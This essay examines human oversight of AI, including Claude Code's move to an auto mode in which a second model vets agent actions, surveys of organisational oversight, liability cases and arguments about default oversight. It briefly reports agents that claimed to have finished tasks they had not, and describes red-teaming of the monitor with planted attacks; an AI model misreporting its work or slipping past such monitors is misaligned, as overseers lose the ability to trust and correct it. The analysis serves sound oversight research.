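Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each command or file change unless they had chosen otherwise. On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions. The company justified the change partly by citing the experiment in which testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through cloud platforms kept the old default for the time being so that their administrators could review the change.

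On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but the data it published come from Claude Code alone. Those data may not carry over well to other apps, because a programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but a user cannot take back an email that an agent has sent to the wrong client.

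Both the old default and the new one are preset in the product, and both are easy to change. A user can return to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut or a menu. An administrator can set one mode as the organisation's default or disable auto mode. Neither has to give Anthropic a reason.

Anthropic reports that 62% of users had already left the old default at least in part, either by running the agent with permission checks bypassed or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system. People don't keep a default for long when it requires dozens of clicks a day and they can leave it with one. Anthropic also made the new default cheaper by no longer charging users on these plans for the second model's checks.

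In auto mode, manual approval returns after repeated blocks. Some actions are off limits while auto mode is on. For example, the second model is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to switch modes or run the command personally.

Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to a business's live systems, but this is only advice. Unless someone has chosen a different default, a new session starts in auto mode, whether the project is a hobby website or a bank's payment system.

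### Whether people still oversee the agent

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories that Anthropic published, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests, proposed code changes that people can review before adding them to the product. The engineer had approved none of the steps but could still reject the results.

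People in these companies have also kept direct control of some actions. The Nuro engineer approves each comment when the agent reviews colleagues' code, and engineers there ban the most dangerous commands. At Gusto, a software company, an engineer who works on live infrastructure turns auto mode off and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

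In all these cases, human oversight has moved to setting limits before the agent starts, taking over for actions that could do serious damage or reach other people, and reading the finished work. Some has also moved to specialists who test the automated check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and recommended improvements. The share of attacks that the second model missed then fell from 12% to 7%. This testing can make every user's session safer, but the testers do not watch individual sessions and cannot stop an agent that goes wrong.

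Before auto mode existed, the Nuro engineer had begun building a prototype that approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. When auto mode blocks an action, it usually lets the agent look for a safer route, and the agent asks the user only in some cases. The prototype would have kept a person involved in every sensitive action, but with more interruptions.

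Reviewing finished work cannot replace prior approval for every kind of action. A reviewer can reject a bad pull request before it reaches customers, but if the agent has already deleted a customer table, its pull requests might still look excellent. The amount to review also grows. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests. If switching to auto mode caused that increase, a colleague who used to review 20 a week now has 25, and will have to spend more time on them or read less carefully.

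Vorwerck's examples are also favourable, because they come from companies that Anthropic selected, with engineers who know which actions to worry about. A beginner may set no limits, never read the finished code and not know that a second model is checking anything. For that user, the change removed the only point at which a person was supposed to look, and nobody else looks instead. Users had at least chosen auto mode when it was optional, but since August people can use it without having made any decision about oversight.

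The change could also override a company's own rule. Suppose a small software firm on the Team plan has a handbook that requires programmers to approve every command, but nobody set this in Claude Code because it was already the default. From 14 August, the firm's new sessions would have started in auto mode, even though the handbook still required approval and nobody at the firm had decided to change that.

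## Why organisations adopt oversight the law does not require

Most businesses that use AI report that people check what it produces, but surveys rarely establish who checks it or what happens when they find a mistake. Some organisations check because they fear lawsuits, some because they want better work, and some mainly because they want to look careful.

### How common voluntary oversight is

The broadest figures come from Britain, which has no equivalent of Article 14. The UK's technology department, DSIT, commissioned telephone interviews with 3,500 businesses in early 2025 for its *AI Adoption Research* (2026). Of the 700 businesses that used AI, 67% said they applied a significant amount of human input or checking to AI outputs, 17% some, 10% a little and 2% none.

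"Input or checking" covers much more than oversight. Of the businesses that used AI, 85% used it to process or write text and only 7% used agents. In longer follow-up interviews, most businesses said they always reviewed outputs, but the reviewer was usually the employee who had used the AI, and only a few businesses had a set procedure. Proofreading a blog post that ChatGPT drafted is sensible, but nobody has assigned the proofreader to monitor a system. The 67% is therefore closer to a measure of editing habits than of oversight.

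Employees also report less oversight than their employers do. In Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report*, a commercial survey of over 1,000 US workers, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it.

Organisations report less oversight when surveys ask stricter questions. Fifth Quadrant's *Turning responsible AI into practice* reports that 58% of Australian organisations surveyed in 2025 were confident in their human oversight, but only 23% had fully implemented it. The relevant safety standard in Australia is voluntary. Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) says the 23% refers to "specific oversight and control measures". In journalism, the Reuters Institute surveyed 1,004 journalists in late 2024 for *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, and Press Gazette reports that 44% said their publication had guidelines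 on human oversight of AI output.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, while 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions and 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules. Almost all (94%) had a company-wide AI policy or standard, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring.

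These answers cover what firms allow their agents to do, not how carefully anyone reads the approval requests. They also depend on what counts as autonomy. CIO Dive cites a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 93% of financial firms with agents gave them "autonomy". An agent that pays routine invoices within a spending limit could count towards the 93% but not the 2%.

Taken together, the surveys suggest that informal checking is common, while oversight by assigned people with defined powers is a minority practice.

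### Liability for what the system does

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the journey, and Air Canada refused to pay.

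British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. It rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found the airline liable for not taking reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

That reasoning gives companies two motives for oversight. A supervisor who compared a weekly sample of answers with the fare rules might have found the mistake before a customer relied on it. Even if the supervisor had missed it, records of the checks could have helped the airline argue that it had been careful.

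But the ruling did not require a human reviewer, and it does not bind other courts. A company can also respond to liability by withdrawing the system. Reporters who visited Air Canada's website that month found no chatbot there.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) gives manufacturers a different incentive for oversight, because it makes them liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A record of completed reviews is not a defence in itself, so oversight helps the manufacturer only if it makes the product safer or stops the harm.

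The directive also prevents a manufacturer from reducing what it owes an injured person by blaming someone else's mistake. If a faulty health app gives a patient dangerous advice and a nurse who should have noticed does not, the manufacturer still owes the patient full compensation, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the clinic under national law. The manufacturer therefore has more reason to build a control that works than to write "the customer is responsible for oversight" into a contract.

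This pressure will be slight for many systems outside the high-risk list. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt. It also would not compensate a company whose coding agent had wiped its customer database.

Some managers also face personal consequences. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA will use existing rules, including those on senior managers, to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing that involves AI agents. This gives those managers a strong reason to know who can stop an agent. Regulators are more likely than the industry to place primary responsibility for AI on the financial institution that uses it. In Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in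 Financial Services Report* (2026), 38% of regulators did so, compared with 18% of the industry.

### Systems that may become high-risk later

A document summariser may become a high-risk system if an employer starts using it to rank job applications. The employer can comply more easily if the software already keeps logs, shows the original documents and lets staff correct the results. Some of these features are hard to add later, and adding logging will not recover records of earlier use.

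Suppose these controls cost €20,000 to build during development and €60,000 to add after launch. If compliance were their only benefit, building them early would save money on average when the system had more than a one-in-three chance of becoming high-risk. If the controls also prevent ordinary mistakes, building them early can be worthwhile even when that chance is lower.

Uncertainty about the rules is common. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, five of whom were confused about how the AI Act would affect them. It is harder to show that such confusion leads to more oversight. The closest evidence is the AI Pact's pledges on human oversight, but their signatories are mainly preparing for duties they already know about. Uncertainty also leads some businesses to go without AI. In the DSIT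 survey, 28% of businesses named unclear regulation as something that had kept them from adopting it.

The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules has weakened this motive, because providers have less reason to spend the €20,000 now.

### Customers who prefer a person

Businesses often expect human oversight to win customers' trust. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025) includes maintaining human control among its practices and lists trust among the reasons to follow them. Customers say they prefer human oversight. The FCA's *AI consumer research* found that people become less willing to use AI for financial services as it becomes more autonomous, and *What the public wants* (2025) reports a similar attitude among news audiences in six countries.

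People do not always act on what they tell researchers, so an experiment is more informative than asking them. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks to test how customers respond when a banker is involved in AI advice about investing in personal loans.

The researchers trained an AI to predict which loans borrowers would fail to repay. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk rating and made a final recommendation, which differed from the AI's in 30% of cases. Their recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

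In the second stage, customers at two branches decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, before and after receiving advice. The researchers provided the money and paid out the result of one decision to a randomly chosen group of participants. The analysis covered 130 customers. One group received the AI's advice, a second received advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and a third received the banker's advice without learning that AI was involved.

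Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. Part of the advice differed between the groups, but on the four loans where it was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% when the AI worked alone. The effect was clear for riskier loans, at 21 points, but the 9-point effect for safer loans could have been chance.

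Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by 44.9%. They calculated this from the logarithm of each payoff, which gives very low payoffs a lot of weight, so the average gain in euros may have been much smaller.

The banker had not measurably improved the advice. Customers who thought it came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI, so they do not seem to have valued the combination. In a follow-up online experiment, the researchers traced the effect mainly to emotional trust in the adviser and found no evidence that people expected the advice to be more accurate.

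A bank could therefore profit from involving a person even if that person caught no errors. Customers gained here because seven of the ten recommendations were right. Yang and colleagues warn that the same trust could hurt customers when an AI is unreliable.

### Insurers, buyers and professions

Insurers can make oversight cheaper than going without it by charging more to cover unsupervised systems or refusing to cover them. They have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A company with such an exclusion in its policy would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, so it would have more reason to check the chatbot's answers.

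However, insurers do not necessarily ask for a human reviewer. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched insurance for chatbot errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when a system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. A policy like that rewards accuracy, whether it comes from a reviewer or from a better model.

Buyers can insist on oversight in a contract, but many do not look closely at what they buy. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report on the Bank of England survey, says that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' AI systems, while 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Ten of the 15 professionals whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance. Suppliers whose customers want only assurances have much less reason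 to test their oversight than to describe it well.

Professional bodies can set expectations for individuals whom a contract does not cover. In England and Wales, the judiciary's guidance on AI, last updated in October 2025, tells judges to check the accuracy of any information from an AI tool before relying on it. Judges remain personally responsible for everything produced in their name, and the guidance recommends against using AI for legal research. A tool that helped a judge research and interpret the law would probably be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but the Act does not apply to English courts. The guidance gives no figures for how often judges check or what they find.

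The IFoA is the British professional body for actuaries, who calculate financial risks. Its paper *It's Still Not Magic* (2026) warns that AI output can be useful and sound confident but still be wrong, and it treats the limits of a "human in the loop" as an unresolved tension.

### Better work at a hospital and a news agency

In 2023 UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, began using AI to draft replies to patients' messages. The software cannot send a draft by itself, so a doctor has to edit and send it, or discard it and write a new reply. No AI law required this, although doctors were already responsible for what they told their patients.

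In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale and colleagues reported that doctors with access to the drafts spent 21.8% longer reading messages and sent replies that were 17.9% longer, while the time they spent replying did not change. Although the arrangement saved no measurable time, the researchers thought it might make the work less tiring because doctors had something to start from. The study did not measure how many mistakes the doctors caught.

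California later gave hospitals a legal reason to keep such a check, though it did not require one. Since January 2025, health providers there have had to label clinical messages written by generative AI unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them.

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, used human review to improve an automated system. In July 2014 it began automatically generating company earnings stories from financial data. Editors checked the stories at first, recorded the errors and had the supplier correct the software. By October most stories were going out without human intervention. AP reported in January 2015 that it was publishing more than 3,000 of them a quarter, about ten times as many as its staff had written before, and with fewer errors.

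AP has been stricter with generative AI, which can invent facts instead of filling in a template. Its 2023 standards told staff to treat the output as "unvetted source material" and not to use it to create publishable content. This makes sense because an editor can trace a wrong profit figure to a line in a database, but an invented quotation may have no source.

Checking AI output can be dull even when it improves the result. LMU's *With reservations the spread of AI in UK journalism* suggests that tasks such as this may help explain why some journalists feel they have too much low-level work. If a newsroom introduces review without allowing time for it, staff may resent and skip it.

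### Why some organisations cut human review

AP dropped most of its checks because errors had become rare and the stories followed a fixed pattern. Those are good reasons, provided someone keeps watching for new kinds of error. Some businesses DSIT interviewed had much weaker reasons for not checking. One large company used ChatGPT mainly to save time and told interviewers that no oversight was required.

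Volume is another common reason. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that the amount and speed of AI-written code make manual review increasingly ineffective, even though 55% of industry respondents to its survey named loss of human oversight as a leading risk. A company facing this can slow down the AI, pay for more reviewers or let more code through unread, and the last option is the cheapest in the short run.

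Speed also matters to companies that release products often. NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments its staff carried out before changes to its apps. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. Whether this is safe depends on how well Meta identifies low-risk changes.

Uber's self-driving car tests show what can go wrong when a company misjudges what a reviewer contributes. The cars originally carried two employees, but Uber cut this to one because it regarded the second person's job as recording data. In March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, while the sole operator was looking at a phone. When Uber resumed testing on public roads later that year, it put two people in each car again.

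### Reassurance for show and convenient blame

After the crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. US accident investigators found that the operator's inattention was the immediate cause, but they criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, which is much the same problem as automation bias.

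This shows why a company might benefit from having someone to blame, though it does not show that Uber employed the operator for that reason. An employer can name a "responsible reviewer", send that person 400 cases a day and point to their signature when something goes wrong, and the reviewer may lose their job. Under rulings like the one against Air Canada, the customer can still sue the company, so the signature protects managers better than it protects the organisation.

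Companies can also have a commercial reason to offer reassurance only for show. The savings-bank customers responded to the banker's presence, so a company could get much of the benefit by advertising "human-reviewed" advice while spending almost nothing on the review. McCormack and colleagues note that voluntary AI ethics principles have led to accusations of "ethics washing", in which a company publishes principles to improve its image. The Australian gap between 58% confidence and 23% implementation could reflect the same thing, though many of those organisations may sincerely overrate their controls.

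Most organisations probably have several motives for adopting oversight, and outsiders cannot observe them directly. Outsiders can instead look for evidence that would be expensive or embarrassing to produce if the oversight were not serious.

| Evidence | Serious oversight | Reassurance for show | Shifting responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | The employer sets aside enough time for the number of cases | Nobody has time set aside | The reviewer must sign more cases than they can read |
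| Overrides | They take effect and lead to repairs | Nobody records them | Managers discourage them but blame the reviewer for missed errors |
| Tests with planted errors | The organisation runs them and acts on poor results | It has a policy but no tests | It uses the results only to discipline staff |
| After a serious mistake | The system, workload or staffing changes | The company issues a statement | The reviewer is replaced and little else changes |

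Oversight that customers never see is especially informative about an organisation's motives. An online shop that advertises human review of refunds may do the review for publicity, but it gains none from having someone check a weekly sample of its internal summariser's work. How the shop budgets for review is also informative. If its refunds double and it pays for more review time or formally narrows what its clerks must check, it is taking the review seriously. Its promise of human review has become mostly marketing if it leaves the same clerk to approve twice as many refunds without changing what its website says.

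## Whether oversight should be the default outside the high-risk list

Suppose a company uses 50 AI systems that the EU AI Act does not classify as high-risk, and five of them could do serious damage. Without a default of human oversight, someone has to notice those five and argue for overseeing each one, and a dangerous system can go live unsupervised because nobody thought about it. If oversight is the default, staff have to justify exempting the other 45. That takes more paperwork, and the company will probably oversee a few systems that don't need it. The default is worth having if missing dangerous systems does more harm than the extra paperwork and unneeded oversight.

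Whether oversight should be the default depends largely on what the default requires. It could require a person to approve every action before it takes effect. Or it could let the system act by itself, as long as an assigned person can understand what it is doing, override its outputs and stop it. The second version is closer to Article 14, and several of the best-known objections to human oversight apply only to the first.

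### The argument in five steps

1. AI systems outside the high-risk list can also cause serious harm.
2. A person who is able to intervene can prevent some of that harm.
3. Building in this ability early is cheap compared with the harm.
4. Organisations tend to leave it out unless something prompts them to include it.
5. Therefore the ability should be present unless there is a reason to omit it.

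This argument supports the ability to intervene. To support default approval, it would need a much stronger second premise, namely that people who approve each action catch enough errors to justify the work.

### Harm outside the list

A critic of the first premise can point out that legislators have already decided which uses endanger people, that the European Commission can add to the list, and that the remaining systems are mostly spam filters, shopping assistants and software that tidies up meeting notes. In a 2023 white paper, the British government described a chatbot as having "little need for human oversight or intervention", in contrast to AI that helps to prioritise patients (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026).

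"Chatbot" describes a technology, but the danger depends on what people use it for. A chatbot for people who feel low is probably a medical device if the provider sells it as a treatment for depression, and it may be high-risk for that reason. The same chatbot sold as a companion will usually fall outside the high-risk list, even though the same users may tell it that they are planning to kill themselves.

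Coding agents are also not on the high-risk list, although one can wipe a live database in seconds. Other harm builds up slowly. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a research-group leader's correspondence and declines low-priority meetings. Each refusal looks reasonable, but together they cut a student off from supervision.

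The critic is still right that most unlisted systems are fairly harmless. The first premise therefore supports a default that an organisation can easily set aside. It would be a poor reason to oversee every spam filter as closely as a surgical robot.

### What a person can prevent

Evidence that people miss most errors in routine review counts against the second premise. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. Scale is another reason to automate supervision. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) consider automated supervision preferable where the volume of information and the accuracy required far exceed human ability, as in monitoring electricity distribution.

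These findings are a serious problem for default approval. If a company has to choose between an employee who clicks through 60 prompts and an automated check that has done well in tests, it should choose the automated check. Default approval also wastes people's attention, because a clerk who must approve 500 refunds for broken mugs has less time for the one disputed holiday refund.

This objection applies less to the ability to intervene. An automated check needs someone who can change its rules, deal with what it blocks and switch the system off if the check fails. That person doesn't have to find every problem by reading outputs, because a complaint or an alarm may reveal it. If a customer reports that a shop's refund chatbot is misquoting the returns policy, the shop needs an employee who can correct it the same day, even if that employee would never have spotted the mistake while reviewing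 500 conversations.

A harder objection is that a person's intervention can cause a disaster. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded the reactor had too much water and shut off the backup pumps that the automatic system had started. More than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

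The operators had the power to override the system but lacked the information to use it well. An override button therefore satisfies the default only if the overseer can also understand what the system is doing. If an automatic safeguard is more reliable than the person watching it, the organisation may have good reason to make that safeguard difficult to override, though it can still let the person stop everything else.

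### What early design costs

Stop functions and logs are often cheap, but staffing them is expensive because someone has to know the system, be on duty and practise stopping it. Across 50 systems, these costs could exceed the damage the company avoids. Few published figures show how much early design saves, so the third premise rests mainly on reasoning about particular cases.

If a coding agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a €500,000 loss, the expected loss is €10,000 a year. Logs, a stop function and an annual drill that together prevented a third of that would be worth about €3,300 a year, so a company that can provide them for €2,000 a year should do so. For an internal summariser with the same 2% chance of causing a €5,000 loss, the same controls would be worth about €33 a year, and hardly any company could provide them for that.

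The third premise is therefore true of some systems and false of others. A default can still work if a system's owner can leave out the controls by taking a few minutes to write down why. The summariser's owner might write that staff read the original document before acting on a summary, and that mistakes are easy to correct. That reason is sufficient, and no committee needs to approve it.

Being too fast or too complicated for anyone to oversee is a much worse reason to exempt a system. Baum and colleagues argue that if nobody can properly oversee a high-risk agent with current technology, the organisation should postpone using it. The same reasoning applies to an unlisted agent that can do comparable damage. If organisations could avoid the default by showing that oversight is impossible, the least controllable systems would be the easiest to exempt.

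### Whether organisations need prompting

The fourth premise may seem unnecessary because many organisations already oversee AI voluntarily. On this view, a default would mostly add paperwork for companies that already do so.

However, surveys suggest that most of this oversight is informal checking, and that oversight by people with assigned powers is much rarer. Gaube and colleagues stress that human oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to designate people, train them and give them a place in its structure. If an employee who happens to proofread a chatbot's answers leaves, the checking may stop without anyone noticing.

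This is still the least well supported premise. The surveys don't separate companies that considered oversight and rejected it from companies that never thought about it, and only the second group needs prompting. A default would make the difference visible, since a company that left out oversight would have to record its reasons.

A default also has to be one that users will keep. Most Claude Code users gave up at least part of default approval, but a log and a stop function seldom interrupt anyone, so users have little reason to remove them. Users may still forget these controls exist, so someone should test them.

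### Reassurance without a check

Even if all four premises are true, making oversight the default could do harm by encouraging checks that exist only on paper and make a system look safer than it is. Ben Green gives a similar warning in his critique of government oversight policies.

Wilson and colleagues call one form of this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Companies and commentators use phrases such as "human in the loop" to present a system as favourably as possible without disclosing its likely drawbacks. The phrase suits this purpose because "in the loop" has two meanings. In a control loop, a controller receives information from sensors and sends instructions back to the machine. When a friend promises to keep you in the loop, you expect only information. A clerk who receives a copy of every refund decision but cannot change any of them is in the loop only in the second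 sense, though customers who read about a "human in the loop" will probably assume the clerk has some control.

They propose asking what effect the person has on the decisions and what evidence shows it. If the person has no evident effect, the claim is probably humanwashing. Their paper is about language and does not measure how many companies do this, but these are good questions to ask a supplier.

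Humanwashing can happen under either default. A company can advertise a reviewer who approves 300 cases a day without reading them, or a stop button that isn't connected to anything. The proposed test needs some care with stop functions, because a good one may go unused for two years and have no more evident effect than a fake one. A company can tell them apart only by running a drill, so it should not count a stop function as oversight until someone has used it successfully on a realistic fault.

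### Blame for the nearest person

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The blame damages the person's reputation but protects the technology's, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Two weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming it primarily on human error. The operators made mistakes, but the control room hid the information they needed, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began. Press coverage of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, also concentrated on the pilots. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot handed over control, one pilot raised the nose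 when he should have lowered it. The angle then became so extreme that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning, which came back each time a pilot began to correct the mistake.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona followed the same pattern. Uber's software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time, were off because Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the operator.

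Experiments suggest that people hold a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate is an AI, even when they don't know which of the two made it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked 1,801 people in four experiments about a two-member team that had mishandled bank loans. One member was a human, and the other was either an AI or another human. On a 100-point scale, participants assigned between 7 and 14 points more responsibility to the human whose teammate was an AI, even when they had to imagine being that human. This is probably because they thought the AI had less freedom to act otherwise. The cases were imagined, so the effect in a real investigation could be larger or smaller.

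Human oversight of everyday AI can shift blame from the system to the person checking it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a medical chatbot that recommends a harmful drug. The hospital blames the nurse whose job is now to check the chatbot, and nobody criticizes the chatbot.

This objection also applies to both defaults. If approval is the default, someone has approved every mistake, and if overseers are only able to intervene, they can be blamed for not doing so. The reactor's operators and the Air France pilots took the blame partly because they were able to intervene. An organisation that adopts either default without giving its overseers time and information may only be deciding in advance who will be blamed when something goes wrong.

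Human operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault except through patients' reports of pain, and that investigators had spent months on the causes before the story became public. A company can prepare for a fair investigation by logging what the overseer could see and do at each moment, as well as what they clicked. *Don't blame me* (2026), which reports an experiment with 274 people who monitored a simulated drone, recommends interfaces that give overseers the knowledge and control that moral responsibility requires.

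Baum and colleagues suggest separating having to answer for a harm from being to blame for it, which people often confuse. The research-group leader owes the neglected student an explanation, even if her instructions to the agent were careful and she could not have foreseen the problem. She may be able to show that the refusals were justified or that her mistake was excusable. Blame is appropriate only if she can do neither. On this view, the person who must answer is the one who chose the agent's task and limits. That is fairer than blaming whoever was on shift, but the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues give little reason to expect an angry public to respect the distinction.

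### Someone who can hear and answer

The case for oversight by default has so far depended on preventing harm, but another argument would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. If an automated decision denies you something important, you may want to explain your circumstances to someone who can understand them and change the decision. You may be owed that chance whether or not it changes the result.

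In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Behrends, Basl and Grant argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes violate these duties. In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka goes further about grave decisions by people such as judges and doctors, arguing that a patient who is refused life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it means for that patient's life. Susienka holds that an AI cannot take on this responsibility, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as the experts. Susienka also doubts that letting people override the AI is enough, because those under pressure to follow it will seldom do so.

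If Susienka is right, the ability to intervene is too weak a safeguard for life-changing decisions by people, such as judges and doctors, who already have special duties to the person affected. But few systems outside the high-risk list are involved in such decisions. The argument does not cover a refusal to refund a mug, for example.

Another version of the argument appeals to mercy. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that a humane legal system needs mercy and that mercy can't be automated. They connect mercy with the fact that a human judge could one day be on trial. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that this shared vulnerability serves further goals, which a system of AI judges might achieve in other ways. Another possible objection is that mercy is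 discretionary, so nobody has a right to it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) rejects a general right to have a human make the state's decisions. He considers four kinds of justification for one, including accuracy and the chance to take part and give reasons, and finds that none supports it. He recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Even so, Huq thinks people are owed a "well-calibrated machine decision" that respects privacy, equality and due process.

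He thinks dignity may even be a reason to prefer the machine. Being ranked in two minutes by an overworked official can be more humiliating than being ranked by a computer, and the official may dislike you. Cary Coglianese agrees in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), citing the fully automated tool that eBay offers buyers and sellers for resolving disputes. Customers who have used it are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute.

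Huq and Coglianese argue persuasively against requiring humans to make all important decisions, but less persuasively against giving people someone to turn to after an automated decision. A better background check next year would not have helped Taylor with the application she had already made. The eBay result shows that many people are happy with an automated answer, but not what the unhappy ones should do next.

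A right to be heard also does not require a person to make the first decision. *The right to human decision* distinguishes a right to contest an AI's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decisions, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. The right to contest fits easily with a default ability to intervene, because the system can decide most cases and a person can reverse the result. British law has moved in this direction. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), it now permits most decisions made solely by machines, but people can give their side, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Critics fear the change will encourage token human involvement.

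EU law protects people less outside the high-risk list. The AI Act's Article 86 right to an explanation of certain significant decisions, described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), covers only systems listed in Annex III. Article 22 of the GDPR can fill part of the gap, but it has had limited success so far. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that it has failed to achieve any of its purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and wants people involved before, after and "above" the loop.

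An organisation can adopt the practical tests in the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Legibility, answerability, and refusal*. The person affected should receive an explanation they can understand and be able to reach a human with the power to change the outcome. Their complaint has to be able to make a difference, so an email address that only sends an automatic apology would fail. The organisation should also measure how long complaints take to resolve.

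### The two defaults in practice

For the refund chatbot, requiring human approval by default is the wrong choice unless the reviewers are unusually good. Giving staff the ability to intervene works well, because a clerk can reverse a refusal and the shop can switch the chatbot off without losing anyone's claim. A customer who disagrees with a refusal should be able to reach that clerk. For very small sums, the shop might reasonably let a second automated check settle the dispute, or just pay.

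The coding agent is a harder case. Requiring approval by default fails because people stop reading the prompts, but being able to stop the agent is not enough either, because it may delete a database before anyone stops it. The programmer should therefore require approval for the few irreversible actions and keep a backup that the agent cannot reach. The programmer also needs to see the real state of the files and databases, because in a live test by Shapira and colleagues, cited by Baum and colleagues, some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. The argument about being heard matters little here, since the agent rarely decides anything about a person.

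The mental-health chatbot is the clearest example of why human approval of every message fails. If it sends 20,000 messages a day and a counsellor needs 30 seconds to approve each one, approval takes about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Users would have to wait for every reply, and strangers would read their private thoughts. Some users may have chosen a chatbot because no person was listening, which is Huq's point about dignity applied to another setting. If software instead picks out the 200 most worrying messages each day, one counsellor can spend more than two minutes on each during a single shift.

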